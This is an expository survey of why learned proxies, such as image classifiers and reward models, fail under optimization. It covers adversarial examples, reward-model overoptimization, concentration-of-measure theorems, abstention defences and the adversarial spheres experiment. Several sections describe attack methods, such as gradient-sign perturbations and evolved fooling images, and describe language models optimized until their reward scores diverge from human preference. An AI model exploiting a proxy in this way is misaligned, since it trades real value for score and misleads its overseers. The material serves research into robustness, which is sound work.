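# Input dimensionality and the failure of learned proxies under optimization

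## Learned proxies, adversarial inputs and the meanings of dimension

A learned proxy is a machine-learning model that stands in for a judgement that is impractical to obtain every time, such as whether a photograph shows a cat or which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers fit the model to examples of the real judgement, then use its output as a filter or as a target to maximize. These models are often accurate on inputs like their training examples but badly wrong on inputs that a person or an algorithm has optimized against them. One proposed geometric explanation is that images, texts and other rich inputs have thousands of dimensions or more, and an imperfect model may have errors almost everywhere in a space that large.

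In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) demonstrate this pattern with a standard neural network that sorts small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 benchmark into ten classes, such as cat, truck and airplane. The network picks the right class for 94.78% of ordinary test photographs. The researchers started from random coloured static and had an algorithm adjust all the pixels, step by step, to raise the network's probability for a chosen class until that probability passed 90%. The finished images still look like static to a person, but the network classifies them as cats or trucks. The network also fails on real photographs that have been altered very slightly, and its accuracy falls to 0% under the strongest standard attacks.

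The *true value* is what people care about, in this case whether a person would see a cat. With text, the true value is usually human preference, and the proxy is a *reward model*, which gives each response a numerical score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how to build one. People choose the better of two summaries of the same post. The model gives each summary a score r, and training minimizes −log σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The difference between two scores therefore estimates the log odds that people prefer one summary to the other. A language model is then trained to write summaries that score high. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavy optimization made them worse, until the scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

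This is called *overoptimization*, which means optimizing a proxy past the point where the true value starts to fall. Human judgements are expensive, so experimenters often use a second, trusted model in place of the true value, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) did in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* how far optimization can usefully go for a given amount of preference data.

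*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a score that correlates positively with the true value across the situations and actions that some baseline way of acting produces. This excludes a score that always ranks the worst answer first, which would do harm under optimization but was never a proxy. An optimizer has "hacked" a proxy if optimizing it yields less true value than the baseline did. The definition also covers hand-written proxies, such as average vehicle speed, which is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. It places no limit on how wrong a proxy may be in situations that the baseline never produces, and optimization can lead to those situations.

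### Two ways to break a proxy

The classifier above failed in two different ways, and much depends on keeping them apart.

In a *small perturbation* attack, the attacker starts from a good input and changes it so slightly that its true value stays the same but the proxy's judgement flips. The altered input is called an *adversarial example*. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes a method of making one that takes little compute. The attacker works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the network's error, then moves every pixel by the same tiny amount in the direction that raises it. On one large image classifier, a step of 0.007 was enough to change the answer, which is about the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

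The other is *unrestricted maximization*, which searches all possible inputs for the highest score, with no need to stay close to a starting picture. The input it finds may be worthless. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, bred images by mutation and selection, keeping whichever image a network scored highest for each class. For handwritten digits, fewer than 50 generations produced images that no person could read but that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. A network trained on photographs was harder to fool. When the search mutated pixels one by one, the median confidence across 1,000 classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes reached 99%. When it bred regular patterns instead, with symmetry and repetition, the median rose to 88.11% after 5,000 generations. So how an optimizer represents its candidates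 matters a good deal, even when the network and the number of pixels are fixed.

A proxy can withstand small perturbations but fail under maximization, or the reverse. One scorer might be perfectly stable near every real photograph but give its highest score to a patch of static far from all of them. No small perturbation of a photograph would fool it, but maximizing its score would select the static. Another scorer might have tiny errors near every input. Small perturbations would constantly change the order of near-equal candidates, but the top-scoring input would still be a good one.

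Real attacks vary in how freely the attacker can choose the input. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) use "adversarial example" broadly, for any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, and sort attackers by what they may do. At the strict end, the change must be undetectable. A pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter has more room, since viewers will tolerate cropping as long as they can follow the fight. A spammer can write the message from scratch as long as it carries the advertisement. A thief unlocking a stolen phone can hold anything up to the camera. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would need an undetectable change and found no compelling case. They also call the subject an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once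 people optimize it. An algorithm that maximizes a reward model has nearly as much freedom as the thief, whereas most of the mathematics about dimension concerns the strict end.

### Ambient dimension, intrinsic dimension and unconstrained directions

"High-dimensional" can mean several things. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colour channels at each pixel. That count is its *ambient dimension*. The 224 by 224 images common in larger experiments have an ambient dimension of 150,528.

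Real photographs occupy very little of this space. Choosing 3,072 numbers at random produces static, and practically never a truck. The *intrinsic dimension* of a set of images is the number of independent ways in which they vary, such as viewpoint, lighting and the colour of the truck. It can be estimated by counting neighbours. If points lie along a line, doubling the radius around one of them roughly doubles the number of neighbours within it. On a sheet, the number quadruples, and in d dimensions it grows by a factor of 2^d, so d can be estimated from how fast the count grows with the radius. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used a method of this type in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. They estimated 13 to 26 dimensions for all of CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a far larger and more varied collection. For a single CIFAR-10 class, Salvatore and colleagues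 get about 20 from neighbour distances.

A second measure, the participation ratio, is about 10 for the images. It equals (Σλ)² / Σλ², where λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the images along their principal directions. It is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and equals the ambient dimension if the variation is the same in every direction. Squaring gives the largest variances the most weight, so images with a participation ratio of 10 can still vary slightly in many more directions.

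These figures are approximate. Pope and colleagues warn that nobody can be sure real images lie near a smooth low-dimensional surface at all, and their estimates roughly double depending on how many neighbours they count. As a check, they generated artificial dog pictures from a program with only ten free inputs, and the estimates settled around ten. It seems safe to say that real images have tens of intrinsic dimensions, out of thousands of input dimensions, but the second digit of the estimates is probably unreliable.

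The gap between the two counts consists of *unconstrained directions* in input space, along which the training data hardly vary, so training does not fix what the model does there. For CIFAR-10 trucks, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, Salvatore and colleagues find variances below one millionth along some of these directions. This corresponds to a standard deviation below 0.001, which is about a quarter of the smallest step an 8-bit file can store. These directions are typically fine-grained patterns, such as a faint checkerboard that alternates from pixel to pixel, because the strength of patterns in natural photographs falls steeply as they get finer.

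A linear classifier shows why this could matter. It multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. If every training image contains the same amount of the checkerboard, changing the checkerboard's weight shifts all the training scores by the same constant. The classifier's offset can cancel that shift, so the training images give no evidence about what the weight should be. But adding some checkerboard to a new image changes its score by that weight times the amount added. *Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence* (2018) makes the same point about data on a thin surface, where a step off the surface typically combines several directions with large weights and so changes the output a lot.

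The counts can also change independently. Enlarging an image by repeating each pixel in a two-by-two block quadruples its ambient dimension without changing its intrinsic dimension, and all the new directions are unconstrained. Pope and colleagues tried enlargements of this type, from 16 to 256 pixels a side, and found that a network needed about as many training examples as before to reach a given accuracy on ordinary test images. It needed more examples when they raised the intrinsic dimension. These results concern ordinary inputs and don't show whether the extra directions help an attacker.

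### How large is a small change?

Researchers measure the size of a perturbation in three main ways. Write δ for the list of changes to an image's n coordinates.

- The *l2 norm* is the total straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²).
- The *l-infinity norm* is the largest change to any one coordinate.
- The *mean squared error* is the average of the squared changes, which equals the l2 norm squared and divided by n.

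*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest known perturbations within a chosen size limit. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is an l-infinity norm of 8/255, which allows each 8-bit colour value to change by up to eight steps. A reported figure is an upper bound on the model's accuracy under the worst possible perturbations, since a stronger attack may be found later.

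The choice of measure matters a great deal once n varies. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, convert between measures for this reason. Take a perturbation of total distance 1, spread evenly, on images of two sizes:

| | 32 × 32 image | 224 × 224 image |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Change per coordinate, in 8-bit steps | 4.6 | 0.66 |
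| Mean squared error | 0.00033 | 0.0000066 |
| Share of the typical distance between two images of pure static | 4.4% | 0.6% |

Distances between whole images grow with the square root of n, so the same total distance is about seven times smaller relative to those distances in the larger image. Under a fixed l-infinity limit, the total distance allowed grows with image size instead. Changing every coordinate by 8/255 moves the small image a total distance of 1.7 and the large one 12.2. A claim that large images are easier to attack therefore means little unless we know which quantity was held fixed.

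None of the three norms closely matches human vision. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but counts as a large change under all such norms, and that images at the same l2 distance from an original can look very different from one another.

### The argument from dimension

Goodfellow and colleagues made an early version of the argument using a linear model. The attacker can change each of the input's n coordinates by at most ε, and raises the score most by moving every coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. If the weights have average magnitude m, the score rises by εmn, so the effect grows in proportion to n while the largest change to any coordinate stays at ε. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions to the score mostly cancel. Later work replaced the linear model with more general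 geometric arguments. For one simple artificial dataset, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved a bound in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* that ties any model's error rate to the average distance from an input to the nearest error.

Salvatore and colleagues extend the worry beyond images. Getting AI systems to behave well across an exponentially large space of images and texts, they suggest, may be even harder than making image recognition robust. Generalized to all learned proxies, the argument runs as follows:

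1. The states worth judging (images, texts, designs, situations in the world) have very many dimensions.
2. In a space of very many dimensions, a judge that is even slightly imperfect has errors close to almost every input.
3. Optimizers find those errors.
4. So high dimension explains why optimized proxies break.

The following sections cover each premise separately because each needs its own test. Premise 1 is clearly true of ambient dimension but much less clearly true of intrinsic dimension, so it matters which one the rest of the argument uses.

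Premise 2 has been proved for some idealized distributions. Theorists have rarely checked whether real data resemble those distributions, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues complain. Some researchers reject the premise's whole approach. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues that adversarial examples arise when a classifier's boundary lies close to the data, whatever the number of dimensions, and begins its argument with images that have only two input dimensions.

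Premise 3 depends on the optimizer, which may have trouble reaching an error that exists, as the pixel-by-pixel search for fake photographs did in most classes. Premise 2 and the conclusion also concern different ways of breaking a proxy. Premise 2 is about errors *close to* good inputs, while the static classified as a cat is far from any photograph of a cat.

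## Concentration of measure: why nearly every point can lie close to an error

The claim that an imperfect judge has errors close to almost every input rests on *concentration of measure*, a geometric property of many high-dimensional spaces. In these spaces, if we take any set that is not very small and add every point within a short distance of it, the enlarged set covers almost the whole space. So if the inputs that a classifier gets wrong form such a set, nearly every other input is close to one of them.

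### On a sphere

The simplest case is the sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, which consists of all lists of n numbers whose squares add up to 1. The squared coordinates average 1/n, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size, or about 0.03 when n = 1,001. The sign of the first coordinate divides the sphere into two halves, and a point's distance from the boundary between them is almost the same as the size of its first coordinate. Nearly the whole sphere therefore lies within 0.1 of the boundary. On a globe, this would be like having nearly all the surface within six degrees of the equator.

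No way of dividing the sphere into two equal parts leaves more points far from the boundary than cutting it into half spheres. This follows from the *isoperimetric inequality*, whose familiar form is that a ball has the smallest surface area of all shapes with a given volume. The version for spheres concerns any set that covers at least half the sphere. If we enlarge the set by adding every point within a distance ε, measured along the surface, the result is at least as big as a half sphere enlarged by ε. The enlarged half sphere covers at least a share 1 − √(π/8) exp(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the sphere, which is nearly all of it when n is large.

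Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, turned this into a theorem about classifiers. The proof has four steps:

1. Take a classifier that gives every point on the sphere a label, and choose a class c whose region covers at most half the sphere. (At most one class can be too big for this.)
2. The other labels together cover at least half the sphere. Enlarge their territory by ε. By the isoperimetric inequality, it now covers all but a share √(π/8) exp(−(n−1)ε²/2).
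3. Call a point *safe* if the classifier labels it c and gives the same label to everything within ε of it. The safe points are exactly the ones that the enlarged territory misses, so they make up at most that same small share.
4. The real members of class c may crowd into some parts of the sphere. Let V be their density at its highest point, divided by the density they would have if they were spread evenly. The chance that a random member is safe is then at most V times the share of the sphere that is safe.

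So with probability at least

1 − V √(π/8) exp(−(n−1)ε²/2),

the classifier either gets a random member of class c wrong already, or gives a different label to some point within ε of it. The proof never mentions how the classifier works or what shape its boundaries have.

An ε of 0.1 is about 6% of the typical distance between two random points on the sphere. With this ε and V = 1, raising n from 101 to 1,001 changes the exponent from −0.5 to −5 and raises the bound from about 0.62 to 0.996.

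| Dimensions | Bound for V = 1 | Bound for V = 10 | V at which the bound reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.62 | none | 2.6 |
| 1,001 | 0.996 | 0.96 | 237 |
| 3,072 | 0.9999999 | 0.999999 | 7.4 million |

Setting V = 1 makes the theorem look stronger than it should, because it means the class is spread evenly over the whole sphere. A classifier that assigns at most half the sphere to such a class misclassifies at least half its members even without an attack. If a classifier can label every member of a class correctly while assigning it at most half the sphere, V is at least 2. If ten classes divide the sphere equally, V is at least 10 for each.

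The last column grows in proportion to exp(0.005n). If V grows faster than that as dimensions are added, the bound eventually falls below zero and guarantees nothing. The limit of seven million is easy to exceed. Suppose all members of a class agree on the signs of just 23 of their 3,072 coordinates and are otherwise spread evenly. They then fill one part in 2²³ of the sphere, so V is 8.4 million, which is over the limit. The images in any real class surely have much more in common than that. Losing the guarantee does not make the class safe, though. A typical coordinate is only about 0.02 in size here, so a classifier that relied on those 23 signs would still be easy to fool.

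### On a cube of pixel values

Images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1 fill a cube, not a sphere. For the cube, Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar bound:

1 − U exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

where ε is now the total distance (the l2 norm) and U is the highest density of the class, on a scale where an even spread over the cube has density 1. The theorem as published has −2πε² in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that this is a misprint and that the proof gives −πε².

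The proof uses the normal distribution, for which half spaces gain the least probability of all sets that start with the same probability and are expanded by the same distance. Converting each of n independent standard normal numbers to its percentile gives a random point spread evenly over the cube. The percentile curve is never steeper than 1/√(2π), so the conversion shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.5. Expanding a set in the cube by ε therefore covers at least as much probability as expanding the corresponding set of normal numbers by about 2.5ε, and the half-space result gives a lower bound on that probability.

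The number of dimensions no longer appears in this formula. With U = 1, at least 99.3% of points in a cube of any dimension lie within a total distance of 1 of a point with another label. Dimension still matters, because the same total distance means a smaller change per coordinate in a larger image. In terms of the mean squared error γ, the exponent is −πnγ, so for fixed U and γ the bound approaches 1 as images get larger.

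The cube theorem is almost useless if the attacker faces a limit on the largest change to any coordinate (the l-infinity norm). No general theorem could do much better, as a simple example shows. If a classifier's answer depends only on whether the first coordinate is above 0.5, no attack within the usual limit of 8/255 can change that answer for 94% of evenly spread points, however many dimensions there are. Attackers can do more if they may change a few coordinates by any amount. Shafahi and colleagues show that changing k coordinates is then enough to cause an error for at least a fraction 1 − 2U exp(−k²/n) of points. With U = 1 and 3,072 coordinates, changing 100 of them is enough for 92% of points.

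### Starting from a small set of errors

The theorems above count any change of label as a success for the attacker, so they apply even to a classifier that never makes a mistake. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) instead ask how far a typical input is from the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong.

The main tool is the *concentration function* α(b), the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than b from a set holding at least half the probability. In a concentrated space, α(b) falls very fast as b grows. The argument enlarges the set of errors twice.

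Suppose the classifier's error rate is greater than α(b₁). Then more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error. If they did not, at least half of all inputs would be farther than b₁ from every error, and all but a share α(b₁) of inputs would lie within b₁ of that group. Since the error rate is greater than α(b₁), some error would also lie within b₁ of the group, which is a contradiction. Because the inputs within b₁ of an error make up more than half of the probability, all but a share α(b₂) of inputs lie within b₂ of one of them, and so within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

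On the sphere with 1,001 dimensions, a classifier that is wrong on 1% of points has an error within 0.18 of at least 99% of points. If it is wrong on only one point in a million, the distance rises to 0.25. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten thousand therefore increases the distance by only about 40%. This is the most worrying version of the argument for anyone who hopes to fix a learned proxy by making it more accurate. The argument requires the error rate to exceed α(b₁), so it does not quite show that every nonzero error rate is fatal. If errors became exponentially rarer as dimensions were added, the distance to them would not shrink.

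The result covers many spaces besides the sphere, including the cube, the normal distribution, the set of all orderings of a list and the group of rotations. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses a similar approach with the group of rotations to study image networks with random weights. The distance needed is proportional to 1/√n in some of these spaces and to √n in others only because the units differ. Relative to the typical distance between two points, it shrinks as 1/√n in both cases.

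Sequences of independent symbols are another example, where distance is the number of symbols changed. If 1% of sequences of 10,000 symbols are errors, changing 304 symbols (3%) is enough to reach an error from 99% of sequences. For sequences of a million symbols, changing about 3,035 (0.3%) is enough. Words in real text depend heavily on one another, so these figures do not carry over directly to reward models.

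Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the same two-step argument for an attacker who wants one particular label. If that label covers a share V₀ of the cube, the extra total distance needed is about √(ln(1/V₀)/π). For a label that covers a thousandth of the cube, this is about 1.5, whatever the size of the image. An optimizer is similar because it searches for a high score, not just a different one. But if the high-scoring region's share of the cube falls exponentially with n, the extra distance grows as fast as the cube's diagonal, and the result no longer shows that a high-scoring point is close.

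Mahloujifar and colleagues need the distribution of inputs as a whole to be concentrated, rather than each class to have a bounded density. This condition can also fail. Suppose the data form two tight clumps, far apart, with half the probability in each. If we expand one clump to include every point within some distance of it, we reach none of the other clump until that distance spans the gap. Knowing that one clump contains errors therefore tells us little about how close points in the other clump are to an error.

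### Data from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that images come from a generator, and make no assumption about density in pixel space. The generator is a function that turns d normally distributed numbers, called *latent* variables, into a picture. These variables might control things like lighting or the shape of an object. The generator has to be smooth, so that a small change to the latent variables makes only a small change to the picture.

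Any classifier of pictures also divides the generator's latent space into classes, because each latent point produces a picture. The latent points follow a normal distribution, which is concentrated, so most of them lie close to a boundary between classes. A smooth generator turns nearby latent points into similar pictures, so most pictures also lie close to a boundary. If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor L and no class has more than half the probability, perturbations of size at most η can change the class of at least a fraction 1 − √(π/2) exp(−η²/(2L²)) of pictures. For η = 2L, this bound is 83%.

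If we scale pictures so that their average norm equals that of the latent variables, this average is at least √(d−1). With L = 1, a perturbation of size 2 is then about 20% of the norm of a typical picture when d = 100, and 2% when d = 10,000. The result depends on the number of latent variables, which is much closer to the intrinsic dimension than to the ambient dimension, and not on the number of pixels. The generator can also produce the perturbed picture, so the result concerns inputs on the surface of realistic images.

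Errors off that surface are avoidable in principle. Fawzi and colleagues modify a classifier so that it first replaces each input with the nearest picture the generator can make. Fooling the modified classifier with any input takes a perturbation at least half as large as fooling the original with generated pictures alone. They also show that the same perturbation can fool two accurate classifiers. If the classifiers disagree on at most a fraction δ of pictures, and no class is too large, the lower bound on the fraction of pictures for which one perturbation changes both answers is only 2δ below the bound for a single classifier. If the theorem's assumptions hold, a second model would therefore be a poor safeguard against the first one's errors.

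The team compared its bound with real networks, using a generator with 100 latent variables. For CIFAR-10, the bound implies that a quarter of images can be misclassified after a perturbation no larger than 10% of the image's norm. Perturbations of only about 0.02% fooled two ordinary networks, and fooling a network trained on such perturbed inputs (adversarial training) took 0.2%. The ordinary networks were therefore around 500 times more fragile than the theorem requires. Part of the gap probably comes from a cautious estimate of the generator's smoothness, since in the latent space, where smoothness plays no role, the bound was only four to six times the measured values. But the theorem does not explain why the ordinary networks were as fragile as they were.

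The shape of a classifier's regions may partly explain how close points lie to an error. The bound describes the best case, a flat boundary through the latent space, which leaves about 96% of latent points more than 0.05 away. Fawzi and colleagues contrast this with a checkerboard of unit cells, where in 100 dimensions more than 99% of points lie within 0.05 of a cell with the other label. A classifier that divides the space into many separate regions can therefore be far less robust than the geometry of the space requires.

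### What the theorems assume

The results of Shafahi and Fawzi hold for every classifier, including a person sorting photographs. If people can withstand small perturbations of photographs, then at least one assumption must be false for photographs. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that, in that case, natural images could not come from a generator that is both smooth and very high-dimensional. This objection does not apply to Mahloujifar's theorem, which assumes that the classifier already makes some errors, because a person whose judgement defines the right answer makes none.

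The cube bound assumes that the data are spread out, and this is the first assumption to doubt. If images lie on a thin surface inside the cube, U is infinite and the bound gives no information. Shafahi and colleagues propose thickening the surface by adding a little noise to each pixel, then applying the theorem to the noisy data. That makes U finite, but it may still be enormous. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cite a theorem by Pal and colleagues showing that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has a *localized distribution*, meaning that nearly all its mass sits in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the ambient dimension grows. The classes must also be well separated. When Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured real image classes, they found them so localized that the cube bound fell below zero.

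The theorems also assume that a small change to an input preserves its true label. If a small change turns a handwritten 3 into an 8, the classifier should change its answer, but Shafahi's theorem counts this as a successful attack. Mahloujifar and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the classifier's answer with the true label of the *altered* input. For accurate classifiers, the two ways of counting nearly agree if small changes almost never alter the true label.

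*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that a classifier can make two kinds of mistake when the norm and human judgement disagree. Each image has a smallest perturbation that changes its true class. A classifier trained to ignore only perturbations smaller than this may still react to larger ones that leave the true class unchanged. If it is trained to ignore larger perturbations too, it learns to ignore some that change the true class. The second mistake can be just as harmful in a learned proxy, because the proxy keeps giving a high score after the true value is lost.

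### Letting the judge say "don't know"

The proofs on the sphere and the cube also require the classifier to label every point. If it can answer "don't know", the labelled regions can be tiny and far from any region with a different label. Shafahi and colleagues note that an attacker can still push good images into the "don't know" region. This would be a serious problem for a system that reads road signs. It matters less for a proxy used as a target, since an optimizer gains nothing from an input that the proxy does not score.

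*On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) proves that a classifier's robustness can depend heavily on whether it may refuse to answer. The attacker can move a network's internal representation of an input any distance, but only along a random line. This representation is a list of numbers that a tiny change of pixels may shift a long way. If the classifier must always answer, then for at least one class the attack works nearly half the time on almost every member. In a ball so large that all the data sit near its centre, at least one class occupies no more than half of the ball, so a random distant point has about an even chance of carrying a different label.

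Their alternative gives an input the label of its nearest training example if that example is within a distance τ, and otherwise refuses. An attacker now has to land within τ of a training example of another class. If the nearest such example is a distance r away, the chance that a random line passes within τ of it is at most about (Cτ/r)^(n−1), where C is a constant and n is the number of dimensions of the representation. For small τ, this bound shrinks as n grows, so high dimension helps the defender. But a smaller τ also makes the classifier refuse more ordinary inputs. The guarantee also depends on the line being random, and an optimizer that can choose its direction would move straight toward the example.

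*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker submit any test inputs. The learner sees the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before it decides which to refuse. For rules of limited complexity, the learner is guaranteed to make few errors on the batch and refuse few ordinary inputs.

Knowing when to refuse an input is itself hard. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a detector that works against perturbations of size ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands perturbations of size ε/2. The classifier searches everything within ε/2 of its input for a point that the detector accepts, and uses that point's label. The original, unperturbed input is one such point, and any other accepted point is within ε of the original, so it must have the right label. The search would take far too long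 in practice, but Tramèr used the result to check 14 published detectors and found that 12 of them, if they worked as claimed, would imply classifiers far more robust than any known.

### Whether an attacker can find the errors

These theorems show that nearby errors exist, but not that anyone can find them. In 3,072 dimensions there are far too many directions to try one by one.

For some distributions, finding the errors is provably feasible. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, consider inputs with n independent coordinates and a classifier with a constant error rate, such as one in a thousand. They give an algorithm that turns almost any input into an error by changing a number of coordinates proportional to √n, in time polynomial in n. The algorithm only needs to query the classifier, the true labels and a source of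 typical inputs. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) extends this result to error rates that shrink polynomially as n grows.

In some tasks, errors exist close to most inputs but an attacker cannot feasibly find them. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) construct such a task in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* by attaching a short digital signature to every input, along with the key for checking it. The classifier refuses any input whose signature does not match. Most inputs still have a wrongly labelled input with a valid signature nearby, but to produce it an attacker must forge the signature. The attacker can't substitute a different key either, because the key is written in a redundant code that takes many changes to alter. Garg and colleagues also construct a version in which the classifier must always answer. They leave open whether a practical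 task such as image classification could be protected this way. Ordinary image networks have no such protection, and a single step of the method that Goodfellow and colleagues described in 2014 is often enough to find an error.

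## The two-spheres experiment

The concentration theorems cover every classifier, so they do not show where a trained network's errors lie. Gilmer and colleagues measured this in 2018 on artificial data whose geometry they knew exactly. Their paper, *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, is better known by its original title, *Adversarial Spheres*.

The data lie on two concentric spheres in n dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. Each example is a random point on one of the spheres, and the classifier has to tell which. The correct rule is to check whether the point is more than 1.15 from the centre. The data vary equally in every direction, and their intrinsic dimension is only one less than the ambient dimension. The task therefore has no unconstrained directions, so any fragility a network shows on it must have another cause.

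### Errors that 20 million samples missed

The main experiment used 500 dimensions. The researchers trained a standard network, with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, on 50 million random points. They then tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere and found no errors.

The researchers then searched for errors deliberately, starting at a random point on a sphere and taking small steps in whichever direction most increased the network's loss. After each step, they rescaled the point to its original distance from the centre, which kept it on the same sphere and preserved its true label. On the inner sphere, this search found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from the starting points. For comparison, two random points on that sphere are typically 1.41 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

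These errors lie exactly on the sphere that the data occupy, in places where the data are as dense as anywhere else on it. They are counterexamples to some researchers' earlier proposal that adversarial examples always lie off the surface that real data occupy.

Two-dimensional slices through the 500-dimensional space show why random testing missed the network's errors. In a slice along two random directions, the network's boundary is close to the ideal circle between the spheres. In a slice along two directions that the search had found, the network misclassifies the entire circle where the slice meets the outer sphere. Such directions are so rare that none of the 20 million random points came close enough to one to reveal an error.

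### How far away an error can be

For this dataset, Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit on how far away errors can be. If a classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the mean distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. By the isoperimetric inequality, errors of a given total size are farthest away on average when they form a single cap around one pole. In 500 dimensions, a cap that holds just 1% of the sphere already reaches down to a height of 0.10 above the equator, and most points are near the equator.

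| Error rate | Limit for n = 100 | Limit for n = 500 | Limit for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.023 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.037 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.048 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.056 |

Greater accuracy again adds little distance. To double the distance of 0.10 in the first row, a classifier needs an error rate of about 2 in a million, 6,000 times lower than the rate in that row.

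The team compared this limit with 60 trained networks of three designs, the largest of which had 29 million parameters. The training sets ranged from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. In every design, the measured distances were close to the limit. The errors were therefore arranged about as favourably as the geometry permits, and the distances could have been larger only if the networks had made fewer errors.

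That comparison leaves out the most accurate networks, because the researchers estimated error rates from a million samples and some networks made too few errors to count. The network that passed the 20-million-point test is one of these. If its error rate was one in 10 million, its errors could have been 0.23 away on average, and if the rate was lower, they could have been farther. The search found them at 0.18, and it may have missed closer ones. So geometry probably explains most but not quite all of this network's fragility.

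The results also depended on the number of dimensions. The researchers repeated the training at every multiple of 10 from 10 to 100 dimensions. Below 100, the search eventually found no errors from any of 100 starting points, though some may have existed. At 100 dimensions the errors stayed about 0.7 away, compared with 0.18 at 500. Between 100 and 500 dimensions, the measured distance shrank by a factor of 3.9, while the limit for a fixed error rate shrinks by a factor of only 2.2. The rest of the drop presumably occurred because the task got harder, so the same amount of training left a higher error rate.

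### How wrong parameters cancel out

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose errors they could work out with algebra. This *quadratic network* has one hidden layer, squares the value of each hidden unit and adds up the squares. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, it labels a point z by checking whether

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + αₙzₙ²

is greater than 1. The boundary is an ellipsoid that crosses the i-th axis at a distance 1/√αᵢ from the centre. The network is perfect if all these crossings lie between the two spheres, which requires every αᵢ to be between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. A single coefficient above 1 produces errors on the inner sphere, and a single one below 0.59 produces errors on the outer sphere.

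After training on a million points in 500 dimensions, the quadratic network made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, and the researchers estimated its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. But 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside the correct range. These figures are from the paper's main text. A figure caption gives 394 wrong coefficients and an error rate of 10⁻¹¹, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but most of the coefficients are wrong in both versions.

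Errors in the coefficients cancel out on typical points. On the inner sphere, each zᵢ² averages 1/500, so the sum is usually close to the average of the coefficients. If that average is well inside the correct range, individual coefficients can be far outside it without causing many errors. The error rate on the inner sphere is roughly Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function, μ = Σ(αᵢ − 1) and σ² = 2Σ(αᵢ − 1)².

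Suppose half the coefficients are 0.4 and the other half are 1.2, so that every one is wrong. By this formula, the network misclassifies about 1.3% of the inner sphere in 50 dimensions, but less than one point in a trillion in 500 dimensions. In both cases, a typical point on the inner sphere is about 0.26 from an error. The extra dimensions in this example make errors too rare for random testing to find, without bringing them any closer.

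A network can leave much of its input unused and still be accurate. Gilmer and colleagues calculate that in 2,000 dimensions, a classifier that uses only 38% of the coordinates can have an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁴. *Adversarial Attack Type I* (2018) describes a different kind of attack that exploits this. Its example is a quadratic network with 90 hidden units for data in 100 dimensions, which leaves ten directions that have no effect on the output. An attacker can move a point from one sphere to the other along those directions without changing the network's label.

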